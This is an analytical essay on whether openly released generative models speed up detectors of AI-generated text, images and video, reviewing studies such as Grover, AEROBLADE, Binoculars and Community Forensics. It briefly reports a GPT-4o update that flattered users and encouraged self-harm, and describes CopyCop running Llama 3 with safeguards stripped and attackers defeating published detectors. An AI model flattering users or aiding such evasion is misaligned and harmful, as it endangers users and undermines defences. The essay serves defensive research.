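# Do openly released generative models speed up defensive tools in practice?

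## What does it mean to say that open release helps defenders?

Generative AI models are programs that learn from large collections of text, images or sound and then produce new material of the same kind. Training stores what a model learns in its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a language model from August 2025, then run the model on their own machines and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through its own service, where it can watch for misuse and cut users off. OpenAI's GPT-4o, long the model behind ChatGPT, was closed. "Open-weight" means less than "open source", because many developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code that others would need to rebuild the model,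 as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*.

The difference between closed and open models matters most when something goes wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. After outside evaluators noticed, the company restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall.

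A generator is a model that produces images, video, speech or text, such as Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model that makes pictures from written descriptions. A detector is a program that estimates whether a generator made or altered an item; the company Pangram Labs sells one for text. Open release gives generators to people who make fraudulent calls, fake pornography or propaganda, but also to people who build detectors. Supporters of openness argue that defences arrive sooner because detector builders have this access. They make a similar argument about software security, where the same model can find flaws for people who want to fix them and for people who want to break in.

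Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that giving defenders access to model weights allows local defences, faster responses and safety tools that many people can build together. They say that whether overall risk falls depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and attackers obtain them. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models.

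### The Grover experiment

The argument is older than today's models. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues described Grover, a language model they had built to write fake news articles from a headline, a date and the name of a news site. They wanted to study this kind of attack before anyone mounted it at scale. Readers found propaganda more trustworthy after Grover rewrote it, rating it 2.42 against 2.19 for the human-written originals, on a scale that ended at 3.

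"Defending Against Neural Fake News" tested how well detectors could identify news articles written by Grover. The data were 10,000 articles whose text Grover wrote and 10,000 articles by people. Half went into training the detectors and most of the rest into testing them. Each detector labeled single articles as human or machine, so guessing would score 50%. A detector built from Grover itself was 92% accurate, and the paper's abstract gives 73% for the best of the others.

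Part of that gap comes from model size. The Grover detector that scored 92% had 1.5 billion parameters, while no rival had more than 355 million. Among detectors with 355 million parameters, tested against the largest Grover, the one built on Grover scored 79.5%, the one built on OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 70.1%, and the one built on Google's BERT scored 68%. Among the smallest versions of the same three, Grover led by less than four points. Grover still has an advantage at equal size, but it is at most about half the headline gap.

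Zellers and colleagues think a detector that shares the generator's probabilities has an advantage because of the way such models choose words. At each step, the generator assigns a probability to every possible next word. To keep the text from wandering, the program then picks only from the most likely words, for instance those that together hold 96% of the probability. People sometimes use words outside that set. If each word a person writes has a 96% chance of being in the set, a 100-word passage has a 0.96^100, or about 1.7%, chance of staying inside it throughout, whereas Grover's text always does. Grover's own probabilities determine which words are in the set, so a detector with the same probabilities is best able to detect that the text never leaves it.

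All of this assumes that the attacker uses a generator the defender also has. The 92% detector started from an earlier snapshot of the same Grover and trained on 5,000 articles from the generator it was tested on. Zellers and colleagues also tested a harder case, where the defender has only a few of the attacker's articles. Accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. When they filled the rest of the training set with articles from a smaller Grover, accuracy rose to around 78%. So a public generator can help somewhat against a stronger private one, at least when the two are closely related. A Grover detector trained only on Grover's articles also recognised text from GPT-2, which has the same architecture, with 96% accuracy.

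The team concluded that if developers kept generators private, defenders would have little recourse. Secrecy also would not stop a determined attacker, since training the largest Grover had cost only about $25,000 in computing. Rowan Zellers, the paper's first author, made the case at more length in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, and added that a serious adversary would probably train a larger model rather than use Grover's weights. That is a good reason to think the release did little harm, but also to distrust the 92% figure, which applies to attackers who use Grover. The team published only the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups that had applied for it.

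OpenAI ran similar tests on GPT-2, whose weights it released in stages during 2019, but found that the best detector need not be the generator. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector built on RoBERTa, a language model not designed to generate text. It recognised the output of the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, and detectors of this kind consistently beat detectors of equal capacity built on GPT-2 itself. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute, who study extremism, fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it a little more) on extremist writing. Grover, used as a detector without any retraining, then caught only a small percentage of the results, though it hardly ever mislabelled human writing as machine-generated. Anyone with a model's weights, including an attacker, can fine-tune it in this way.

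### From a working detector to less harm

Arguments about openness tend to conflate four stages of a defence: someone builds a tool, the tool works in tests, an organisation that can act on its results (such as a platform or a bank) deploys it, and harm goes down. The Grover paper is evidence about the first two stages, but people cite it as though it also settled the last two.

A tool can do well in tests and still not be adopted. Zellers and colleagues suggested that platforms scan news articles on upload, as YouTube scans videos. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 articles, of which 100 are machine-written, and the detector is right 92% of the time about both kinds. It catches 92 of the machine-written articles, but it also flags 792 of the 9,900 genuine ones. About nine in ten of the articles it flags are therefore genuine, and few publishers would accept such a filter. The problem didn't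 show up in the test because half the articles there were machine-written.

The fake news sites that Grover's makers had worried about did appear. *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023), a report for the news-rating company NewsGuard, identified 49 sites that seemed to be almost entirely the work of AI. In March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) launched a live list of such sites, which advertisers can use to avoid funding them. Pangram Labs' detector picks out candidates and human analysts remove the false positives, which is one way around the arithmetic above. The list held 3,006 sites, more than twice as many as a year before, and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. It had only just gone on sale, so it could hardly have slowed that growth yet. But a detector had first done well against machine-written news in the laboratory nearly seven years earlier, and the sites had still multiplied.

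### Faster than what?

The claim that open release speeds up defence is about two intervals, both starting on the day a model comes out. One ends with the first documented abuse of the model, and the other ends when someone deploys a defence against that abuse. Defenders have had a head start if the defence comes before the abuse.

The news sites give a rough example. ChatGPT opened to the public at the end of November 2022. Sadeghi and Arvanitis documented their 49 sites five months later, and NewsGuard's list appeared a little more than three years and three months after ChatGPT's release. Abuse therefore preceded defence by almost three years. These dates are only approximate markers, because abuse begins before anyone documents it, and Pangram Labs already had thousands of business customers when the list appeared, so detectors were already in use for some purpose. The comparison only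 makes sense between a particular abuse and a defence meant to stop it. The delay before abuse also depends on which release one counts from. Counting from Grover's release in June 2019 would give almost four years before the first documented sites, but nothing suggests that those sites used Grover.

Both intervals are necessary because open release can shorten both. Suppose a model would lead to abuse after 24 months and to a deployed defence after 30 if it were kept closed, but after 6 and 18 months if its weights were released. Release would bring the defence a year sooner, as supporters of openness say it will, but the public would go unprotected for 12 months instead of 6.

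### What would have happened anyway

According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Have Been Used to Create Dozens of News Content Farms* (2023), the 49 news sites relied on chatbots like ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a closed service, so the sites' owners didn't need open weights, and the sites are poor evidence about openness. Judging a release requires comparing what followed with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. An abuse counts against openness, and a defence in its favour, only if a closed model would not have produced it as well.

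CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was producing articles in bulk before it used open-weight models. The security company Recorded Future counted over 19,000 articles on the network's sites by March 2024. Some still contained the operators' instructions to the chatbot, including a request to rewrite a French report with a conservative slant. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) concludes that the text very likely came from OpenAI's closed models. Eighteen months later, the network had its own servers and was probably running two versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 with the safeguards removed, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). CopyCop no longer depended on a supplier that could read its prompts and close its accounts, a change that Recorded Future's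 analysts counted among "marginal improvements". The harm attributable to open release is that independence, along with any articles a closed provider would have blocked.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of reasoning into a six-step procedure for estimating marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what closed models or older technology already make possible. The analyst first identifies the threat and who is likely to carry it out, then establishes how much of the harm exists without open models and which defences are already in place. The analyst then gathers evidence on what open models add, considers how easily new defences could counter the added harm, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of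 the studies incomplete.

They also worked through two cases and reached opposite results. They judged the marginal risk from programs that search software for flaws to be low as of early 2024, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too, with better access to their own systems. They explicitly assumed that defenders would continue to have the better tools. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for decades, but one person can now fine-tune an open image model to depict a chosen victim, and people with no skill can then use it on a laptop. The developer of a closed model can at least make this harder.

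The estimated effect of an open release depends on the baseline. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's pre-release assessment of gpt-oss, compared it with closed models and with open models already available, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. That is the right comparison for a decision about one model. If Meta had never published Llama 3, CopyCop could have downloaded another model, so the marginal effect of Llama 3 alone may be close to nothing. But this comparison does not measure the combined effect of open models. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one even though each step looked acceptable.

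Kapoor and colleagues designed their procedure for risks, and they say it offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against them. The benefits also need to be compared with what defenders could have done without the release. Kapoor and colleagues mention Grover's paper as an example of open models contributing to defence, and the detection of GPT-2's output shows why this comparison matters. In May 2019 OpenAI published texts generated by every size of GPT-2, including the largest, whose weights it held back until November. For those six months anyone could train a detector on the largest model's output without having the model. The RoBERTa detector was trained on this kind of output, so a closed developer willing to share samples could have made much the same defence possible. Openness did help, because RoBERTa itself was free to download, but the generator did not have to be open.

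## What can defenders do with a model's weights that they cannot do through an interface?

OpenAI's samples were enough to train a detector for GPT-2, so weights give defenders an added benefit only where samples are not enough. Research on detection suggests four possible uses for weights: making training data, reconstructing images, measuring how predictable a text is, and running a model privately. Sometimes weights only make the work cheaper. When defenders do need weights, they can often use just part of the generator or a different model.

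### Making training samples

Most detectors learn from labelled examples of genuine and generated material. With an open-weight generator, a defender can make as many fakes as their hardware allows, using any prompt or setting, and knows that every label is right. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), for example, tests image detectors on a collection of 2.3 million real images from the web and about 9.2 million fakes, which four open models generated using the real images' captions as prompts. Each fake is saved in the same format and at the same compression as its real counterpart.

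Defenders can get samples from closed models too. For *AEROBLADE*, Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) collected 1,000 images from each of three versions of Midjourney, a closed image service, from its public Discord server. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) compared versions of one detector trained on different numbers of Stable Diffusion images. At a false positive rate of 5%, the version trained on 162,000 images caught 85.3% of the fakes in a test covering eight generators. The version trained on 10,000 caught 83.8%, and the one trained on 1,250 caught 72.1%. A defender who paid a closed service for 10,000 images would therefore get nearly all of the benefit of the largest set.

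Defenders can sample modified models more easily when they have the weights. Anyone can change what an open image model produces by adding a LoRA, a small file of extra weights, and thousands of such variants exist. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty detectors on ten generators, including LoRA versions of FLUX, an open-weight image model. The accuracy of the best detector available at each generator's release fell from 99.5% for generators from 2022 to 76% for those from 2026. Most of the other detectors performed close to chance on the newest generators. Someone who has the base model and the LoRA can produce training samples from the variant, and some researchers have trained detectors on thousands of generators. But these variants exist because the base model is open, so part of the benefit to defenders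 is help with a problem that open release created.

### Reconstructing images

Stable Diffusion and many other image generators are latent diffusion models, which make a picture in two stages. The model first fills a small grid of numbers, called a latent, with random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt. A decoder then turns the latent into a full-size picture. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures with an encoder and restores them with the decoder. Stable Diffusion's encoder turns a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, into a latent of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, or 16,384 numbers. The latent is 48 times smaller, so the decoder has to fill in a lot of fine detail.

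The autoencoder's encoder compresses a picture, and its decoder restores it. A generated picture came from the decoder, so passing it through the autoencoder changes it very little. When the input is a photograph, the autoencoder returns the nearest picture that the decoder can produce, and the difference is largest in areas with complicated detail.

Ricker and colleagues turned this into a detector that needs no training. AEROBLADE calculates

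Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

where d is a measure of how different two pictures look, based on how an image-recognition network responds to each. A small Δ suggests that the picture is generated. Because a defender rarely knows which generator to suspect, AEROBLADE repeats the calculation with several autoencoders and keeps the smallest result.

The team tested AEROBLADE on 1,000 real images and 1,000 from each of seven generators. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected between 96.3% and 99.9% of each generator's images. A conventional detector trained on 400,000 images did only slightly better. Three of the generators were versions of Midjourney, whose autoencoder is not public. AEROBLADE still detected their images because Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder restored them almost perfectly. Midjourney's autoencoder is presumably very similar.

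Ricker and colleagues pointed out that a company could publish its autoencoder and keep the rest of the generator private, which would give defenders what AEROBLADE needs without giving anyone a working generator. OpenAI has released a decoder for DALL·E 3, one of its closed image models, but in Pandey's test, detection using it caught only about 35% of DALL·E 3's images. The decoder adds random noise while decoding, so it may be unable to return even its own images unchanged. Pandey also couldn't confirm that the DALL·E 3 service used exactly the released version.

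The match has to be very close, so a defender needs the file that made the picture or has to try enough files to include it. Pandey used a related score with eight autoencoders to test images from four versions of Stable Diffusion. The exact decoder caught 94% to 100% of each version's images, while a near-identical decoder caught 7% to 42%. For Stable Diffusion XL, Pandey first tried the autoencoder that its developer distributes separately and caught 7% of the images. The official download contained two versions with slightly different weights, and the second caught all of the images.

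Ordinary image edits can reduce AEROBLADE's detection rate as much as using the wrong decoder does. Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, tested it on images after random compression, resizing, blurring and colour changes. The share of Stable Diffusion images it detected fell from 74.5% to 28.1%, and the share from another open model fell from almost 100% to 4.6%. In Pandey's tests, it detected 5.2% of the fakes in a collection taken from the web, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of genuine images, which is no better than flagging images at random. It also flagged 48% of genuine photographs that were slightly blurred, because a blurred photograph has little detail to lose.

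Hashmi and colleagues use the whole generator to certify genuine images. Their program works backwards from a picture to the noise from which an open generator could have made it, then runs the generator forwards and compares the result with the original. If any generator in its collection reproduces the picture closely, the program gives no verdict, since anyone with that generator could have made the picture. Otherwise, it certifies the picture as authentic relative to those generators. The team set the threshold so that the program would certify at most 1% of generated images.

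This method requires a generator's full weights, so its certificates don't cover closed generators. The method also becomes less useful as open generators improve. A generator from 2022 failed to reproduce 1,116 of 3,000 images from Reddit, but generators from 2024 failed on only 55 to 79, so the share that the program could certify fell from 37% to less than 3%.

### Reconstructions as matched training pairs

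Reconstructions can also serve as training data, and they have worked better in this role than as a direct test. Ordinary training sets often contain accidental differences between real and fake images. Rajan and colleagues examined a strong detector whose fake training images were all 256 by 256 pixels, while many of the photographs were larger. During training, its developers cropped all the images and resized them to one size, which shrank many photographs but no fakes. The detector learned to treat traces of shrinking as a sign that an image was real. When Rajan and colleagues shrank fake images, the detector rated them much less likely to be fake.

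The researchers passed each photograph through an open model's autoencoder and used the result as the fake. The two images have the same content, size and shape, so the detector has to learn the traces that the decoder leaves. Making a fake this way also takes about a tenth of the computation, because it skips the slow removal of noise. With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 reconstructions, a detector caught 83% of fakes at a 5% false positive rate, against 47% for one trained in the usual way on the same number of images. The advantage was smaller with 100,000 of each, at 99.7% against 95.8%.

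The training works much less well when a generator's autoencoder has a very different design. FLUX.1 stores 16 numbers at each position of the latent, while most versions of Stable Diffusion store four. Two versions of the matched-pair detector caught only 10% and 26% of FLUX.1 images, and the usual kind of detector caught 3%. A replication, *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025), also found that detectors trained this way work on generators that share the autoencoder and work poorly on others.

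The pairs are also less well matched than they look. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* that JPEG compression strips fine detail from photographs and the autoencoder puts some of it back, so a detector can learn to treat rich detail as a sign of a fake. Chen and colleagues copied the finest detail from each photograph into its reconstruction and blended the two images. Their detector did 7.2% better than earlier ones on test sets collected from the web.

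Pandey's own detector was trained on 5,000 photographs, their reconstructions and blurred copies labelled as genuine, but no generated images. On the test with eight generators, it caught 87.5% of the fakes, slightly more than the detector trained on 162,000 fakes. But resizing an image once and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, lowered the scores of detectors of this kind by 19 to 27 percentage points. On the web collection, Pandey's detector caught 34% of the fakes, against 84% for the detector trained on generated images. That comparison is hard to interpret because every genuine image in the collection is 500 pixels wide and only one of the 11,170 fakes is, so a detector can do well from size alone.

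The best case for weights so far is that they let defenders make matched pairs, each a real picture and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Defenders can start training a detector on these pairs the day the autoencoder becomes public, before anyone has circulated a fake, even if the rest of the generator stays private. They cannot make the pairs through an interface that returns only finished pictures.

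### Scoring text by its probability

Grover's detector had an advantage because it shared the generator's probabilities. Simpler methods use such probabilities directly, without training a detector. Someone with a language model's weights can run any text through the model and read the probability it gave to each word. An interface that returns only written replies doesn't provide these probabilities.

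The basic measure is log-perplexity, the average surprise of the words in a text. The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, so likely words have low surprise. People tend to write more surprising text than language models do, so the simplest detector flags any text with low log-perplexity.

DetectGPT (2023) makes many slightly altered versions of a passage and measures how the changes affect the probability the model assigns to it. A model's own text tends to sit near a peak of probability, so most changes make it less likely. *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written texts edited by experts, calls this "negative curvature". Changes to a person's text raise the probability in some cases and lower it in others. Fast-DetectGPT saves computing time by comparing the words in the passage with alternatives the model would have offered at the same points.

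An unusual subject can mislead a detector that relies on perplexity alone. The standard example, which *DACTYL* (2025) retells, is a request to GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer contains words that rarely occur together, so its perplexity is high and it looks human. Binoculars, a method that its developers introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), corrects for this with a second language model:

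Binoculars score = log-perplexity of the text under model 1 ÷ log-cross-perplexity between models 1 and 2

The cross-perplexity in the denominator measures how improbable model 1's predictions are under model 2, averaged over the text. This gives a baseline for how unpredictable the words should be in that context. A low score means the words are more predictable than the baseline, and the detector flags the text as machine-written if the score is below a chosen threshold.

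To see the effect of the division, suppose that the two models make identical predictions. After "a cup of", they give "coffee" a probability of 0.8, and "tea" and "soup" 0.1 each. After "the capybara measured the", they give one word 0.4 and three others 0.2 each. The expected surprise is the average surprise over all the options, weighted by their probabilities.

| Context | Word chosen | Probability | Surprise | Expected surprise | Ratio |
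|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cup of | coffee | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| a cup of | tea | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.64 | 3.60 |
| the capybara measured the | likeliest word | 0.4 | 0.92 | 1.33 | 0.69 |
| the capybara measured the | one of the others | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.33 | 1.21 |

The most likely word about the capybara is four times as surprising as "coffee", so a detector using perplexity alone would treat it as evidence of a human writer. Its ratio is still below 1, because any word would have been surprising there. Binoculars adds up each kind of surprise over the whole text before dividing. A text with the most likely word in both places would score (0.22 + 0.92) ÷ (0.64 + 1.33), or 0.58. A text with "coffee" and a less likely word about the capybara would score 0.93.

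Neither of the two models has to be the one that wrote the text. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) used two versions of Falcon-7b, a small open model, and the developers of Binoculars report that it can recognise text from models unrelated to the two it uses. An open language model can therefore help to detect the output of a closed one, but releasing another may help little if defenders already have suitable models.

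These substitutes are only approximate, and recent results are poor. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) tested both newer methods on two collections of text: EvoBench, from 2025, and a 2024 text benchmark also called RAID but unrelated to the image dataset. On EvoBench, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.74 and caught 30% of machine-written texts at a 5% false positive rate, while Binoculars had an AUC of 0.73 and caught 33%. On RAID they caught 25% and 37%. Binoculars caught only 7% of EvoBench's harmful texts, which are short. Plain likelihood, the method Binoculars was supposed to improve on, did better on EvoBench, with an AUC of 0.82 and 49% of texts caught, but it caught only 8% on RAID. Neither collection contains text from the models of late 2026, and methods that miss this much older text are unlikely to be reliable now.

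Jiang and colleagues got much better results by adapting an open model to the task. They left the weights of Qwen3-8B unchanged and learned two "soft prompts", strings of numbers that go in front of a text as a written instruction would. One makes machine-written text more probable, and the other makes human-written text more probable. The detector checks which prompt makes a given text more probable. It caught 93% of machine-written texts on EvoBench and 84% on RAID, although its training data came from neither. Learning the prompts requires access to the model's internals, which a text interface doesn't give.

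They also found that newer open models tend to make better detectors. A 2024 Llama model with about 1 billion parameters outperformed Falcon-7B, which is a year older and has about seven times as many. This is direct evidence that continued open releases can improve a defence, including against generators whose developers release nothing.

### Running and adapting a model privately

Some defenders cannot send their material to an outside company. A bank may hold recordings of customers, and a newspaper may have an unpublished leak. Others need output that a provider's safeguards are meant to block. Someone building a detector for fraud messages wants thousands of realistic examples, a request that looks like fraud to the provider. The Middlebury Institute's researchers didn't need a provider's permission to make their extremist version of GPT-2, because they had the weights. Hugging Face,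 which hosts open models, has used the open-weight GLM-5.2 in software security.

A closed provider could remove much of this obstacle by promising confidentiality and relaxing its safeguards for approved customers. Only defenders whose data cannot leave their own machines, or whom no provider will approve, strictly need the weights. Having the weights saves other defenders negotiation and delay, which can matter a good deal during an attack.

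Running a detector privately can mean accepting lower accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared five commercial detection services, seven general-purpose models that accept images, and 24 open-source detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images. The commercial services had the best median result and the open-source detectors the worst, although the best open-source detector separated real from fake images better than any of the general-purpose models. The ranking is only a rough guide, because the test had 21 genuine images and a single extra false alarm would raise a detector's false positive rate by almost five percentage points. An organisation that runs its own detector also has to supply the hardware, and has no vendor to hold responsible for mistakes.

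### What attackers gain from the same openness

Attackers can train against a published detector, querying it as often as they like on their own machines and adjusting their fakes until it classifies them as real. The owner of a closed detector can at least limit queries and shut down suspicious accounts.

Eddoubi and colleagues measured how much full access to a detector can matter. They altered images using the weights of each of seven image detectors, whose AUCs on unaltered images ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.00 for five of the seven, which is worse than guessing. Because the researchers had altered both genuine and fake images, these detectors ranked the genuine ones as more likely to be fake than the fakes. This was a worst-case test, since the alterations measurably changed the pictures and the researchers did not compress or resize the files afterwards, though doing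 so might have weakened the effect.

Defenders who train a detector on an open generator's output can keep it secret, but this gives only partial protection, because alterations designed against published detectors can also fool others, including commercial ones. With AEROBLADE and Binoculars, there is much less to keep secret, because each consists of public models and a short formula. An attacker can build the same detector a newsroom uses and test fakes on it before publishing them. Attackers with access to the generator itself have further options, such as removing its watermark.

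A defender can still keep private whatever they add to the public parts. Jiang and colleagues' detector, for example, consists of a public language model and two small learned prompts, and an organisation could train its own prompts on its own data and keep them secret. An attacker could then not test fakes on an exact copy of the detector, though a copy trained on similar data might be close enough.

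## Are fakes from open image generators easier to detect?

If a generator's weights help people build detectors, images from open generators should be easier to catch than images from closed ones. *Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors* (Bernabeu-Pérez, Lopez-Cuena and Garcia-Gasulla, 2024) found that they were. The researchers tested seven detectors on images from open models such as Stable Diffusion and from three closed families (Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL·E and Adobe's Firefly). Average recall, the share of fakes caught, was 76.60% for open generators and 45.22% for closed ones. The researchers took this as evidence that detection depends on open science.

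Running a generator on a laptop instead of a company's server doesn't change how its pictures look, apart from any processing the company adds. Openness can therefore affect detection only through how detector builders use it. Detection rates could also differ between open and closed generators because the closed ones are newer, make better images or work differently.

### Explaining the 2024 gap

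The generators' age doesn't explain the 2024 result. The detectors caught an average of 82% of images from open 2022 models and 47% from closed ones. The figures for 2023 models were 77% and 45%. The detectors caught an average of 74% of images from the two open 2024 models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, so these were easier to detect than closed models from 2022.

The choice of test images explains a little of the gap. Two of the seven closed sets were JPEG files from public collections, while all the open sets were PNG files, which lose no detail when saved. The Synthbuster collection allows a fairer comparison, because its maker gave nine generators the same prompts and the researchers list all its images as PNG. On Synthbuster alone, the averages are 77% for the five open generators and 52% for the four closed ones, so the gap shrinks from 31 points to 25.

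Detection also depends on the detector's training. One of the seven, DIMD, was trained on images from a latent diffusion model, the design behind Stable Diffusion. It caught every image from Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 98% of those from Midjourney v5, which is closed, but only 6% of those from Glide, an open model that produces pixels directly instead of decoding a latent. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) gives similar figures for another detector, DRCT, which caught 99.4% of Midjourney v5 images and 14.1% of Glide's. AEROBLADE's success with Midjourney had already suggested that Midjourney's autoencoder resembles Stable Diffusion's. These detectors were good at recognising images from models similar to Stable Diffusion, and most of those models happened to be open.

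Openness did contribute to this, since researchers trained detectors on images from models they could run freely. But they could have used images from closed models instead. Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues trained their detector, SuSy, on images that included 987 from DALL·E 3. It caught 84% of the DALL·E 3 images in Synthbuster, while five of the other six detectors caught 35% or less. Training samples did not always help this much. SuSy caught only 37% of Synthbuster's Midjourney v5 images, although it had trained on images from versions 5 and 6.

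### Does the gap persist?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show a much smaller gap for images, and sometimes none. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports detection accuracy on 33 generators, including the three pairs below. Each pair has an open and a closed model released in the same year. The figures are averages over twelve detectors, counting retrained versions separately.

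| Year of release | Open generator | Accuracy | Closed generator | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Stable Diffusion XL | 85% | Midjourney v5 | 81% |
| 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 | 68% | Midjourney v6.1 | 79% |
| 2025 | Z-Image | 67% | GPT-Image-1.5 | 63% |

The open model was slightly easier to detect in two pairs and clearly harder in the third. Both 2025 models were much harder to detect than both 2023 models. One pair a year is too few to measure a trend, but the table contains no evidence that openness helps much in detecting fakes from newer models. Detection accuracy on Stable Diffusion fell by 17 points between the XL version and version 3, which has a different architecture, even though the weights of both were public.

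Other results support the same conclusion. *Need We Teach Foundation Models What is a Generative Image?* (2026) tested detectors trained only on older face manipulations. One of them, Effort, had an average precision of 72% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where guessing would score about 50%. It scored 52% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 46% on FLUX.1, both newer open models, which was no better than its 55% on the closed model Midjourney v7.

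*REALIS* (2026), a dataset for studying how to detect generated images, compares detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine image. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the hardest of its three test sets, the average AUC was 0.754 for open generators and 0.744 for closed ones. The averages for the other two sets were 0.867 and 0.859. The difference between the hardest set and the others was about ten times as large as the difference between open and closed generators.

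In video, fakes from open generators are still easier to detect. *DF26* (2026) found that two detectors designed for video did substantially better on open generators than on commercial ones. The paper calls this comparison "diagnostic rather than causal", because the two groups also differ in model family, visual quality and processing after generation. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) also found closed models harder to detect. The closed models produced better video on average, and their clips differed more from one model to another, so a detector that learned to recognise one would gain less help with the next.

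### Training on thousands of open models

The strongest evidence that open models help detect fakes from closed ones comes from *Community Forensics* (Park and Owens, 2024). Park and Owens suspected that detectors failed on unfamiliar generators because each detector had been trained on only a few. Hugging Face hosts thousands of image models, many of them hobbyists' modifications of Stable Diffusion. These models run on the same software library, so Park and Owens could write a program that downloaded them in order of popularity, read their settings and generated images from captions.

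The program collected about 400 images from each of 4,763 models. Park and Owens then added 19 models by hand to cover other designs, including generative adversarial networks (GANs), the main type of image generator before diffusion models. With the generators they kept for testing, the dataset contained 2.7 million images from 4,803 models, about 34 times as many models as the largest earlier dataset.

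To isolate the effect of the number of models, researchers trained each detector on 100,000 generated images drawn from between 3 and 3,333 models. Detection improved steadily up to about 1,000 models and then began to level off. All the training models used latent diffusion, yet the detectors also improved at detecting images from GANs and from models that produce pixels directly. In another test, detectors trained on images from 1,000 randomly chosen models beat those trained on images from ten popular ones, whatever the number of images.

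The variety of model designs also mattered. A detector trained on 774,000 images from the hand-picked models identified images from commercial generators about as well as one trained on 1.9 million images from the thousands of similar models. Training on both sets worked best. Another variant of Stable Diffusion would therefore add little to a training set that already covers thousands of them, but an open model with a new design could add more.

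The final detector was 89.2% accurate on 21 generators absent from its training data. A detector trained on GenImage, an earlier collection from eight generators, was 81.8% accurate on the same test. Eleven of the 21 generators were commercial models, including DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6 and Google's Imagen 3. Not all eleven were closed, since two were versions of FLUX.1 with public weights. The 89.2% is an average over generators, so accuracy on the commercial group averaged at least 78%, even if the detector made no mistakes on the others.

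Park and Owens' detector recognised commercial images without training on any, apparently because many commercial models resemble open ones. When Park and Owens sorted images by similarity in the detector's internal representation, most of the commercial fakes it recognised were grouped with images from latent diffusion models or GANs. The same resemblance would have helped DIMD detect Midjourney images. This benefit should shrink if closed developers move to new designs that nobody has released openly.

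Researchers probably could not have built such a collection through interfaces alone, though each modified model is also one more generator for detectors to recognise. Park and Owens considered the error rates still too high for many critical uses, and the commercial models they tested are now at least two years old.

### How much accuracy falls on the next generation

Most tests of unfamiliar generators ignore release dates, so a detector may be trained on a newer model and tested on an older one, an advantage defenders never have. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues, 2025) used AI-GenBench, a benchmark that orders 36 generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date and divides them into groups of four. A detector is trained on the first group and tested on the second, then trained on both and tested on the third, and so on.

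The best of four standard detectors had an average AUC of 0.993 on generators it had trained on and 0.946 on the next four. Its chance of rating a genuine image as more likely to be fake than an actual fake therefore rose from 0.7% to 5.4%. For the other three detectors, AUC fell by 0.06 to 0.07.

Pellegrini and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by changing how they trained the detector, without access to any future generator. They compressed the training images repeatedly, as social networks do, and showed each image to the detector more often. This raised the AUC on the next four generators to 0.974. Defenders could have made this improvement without another open release.

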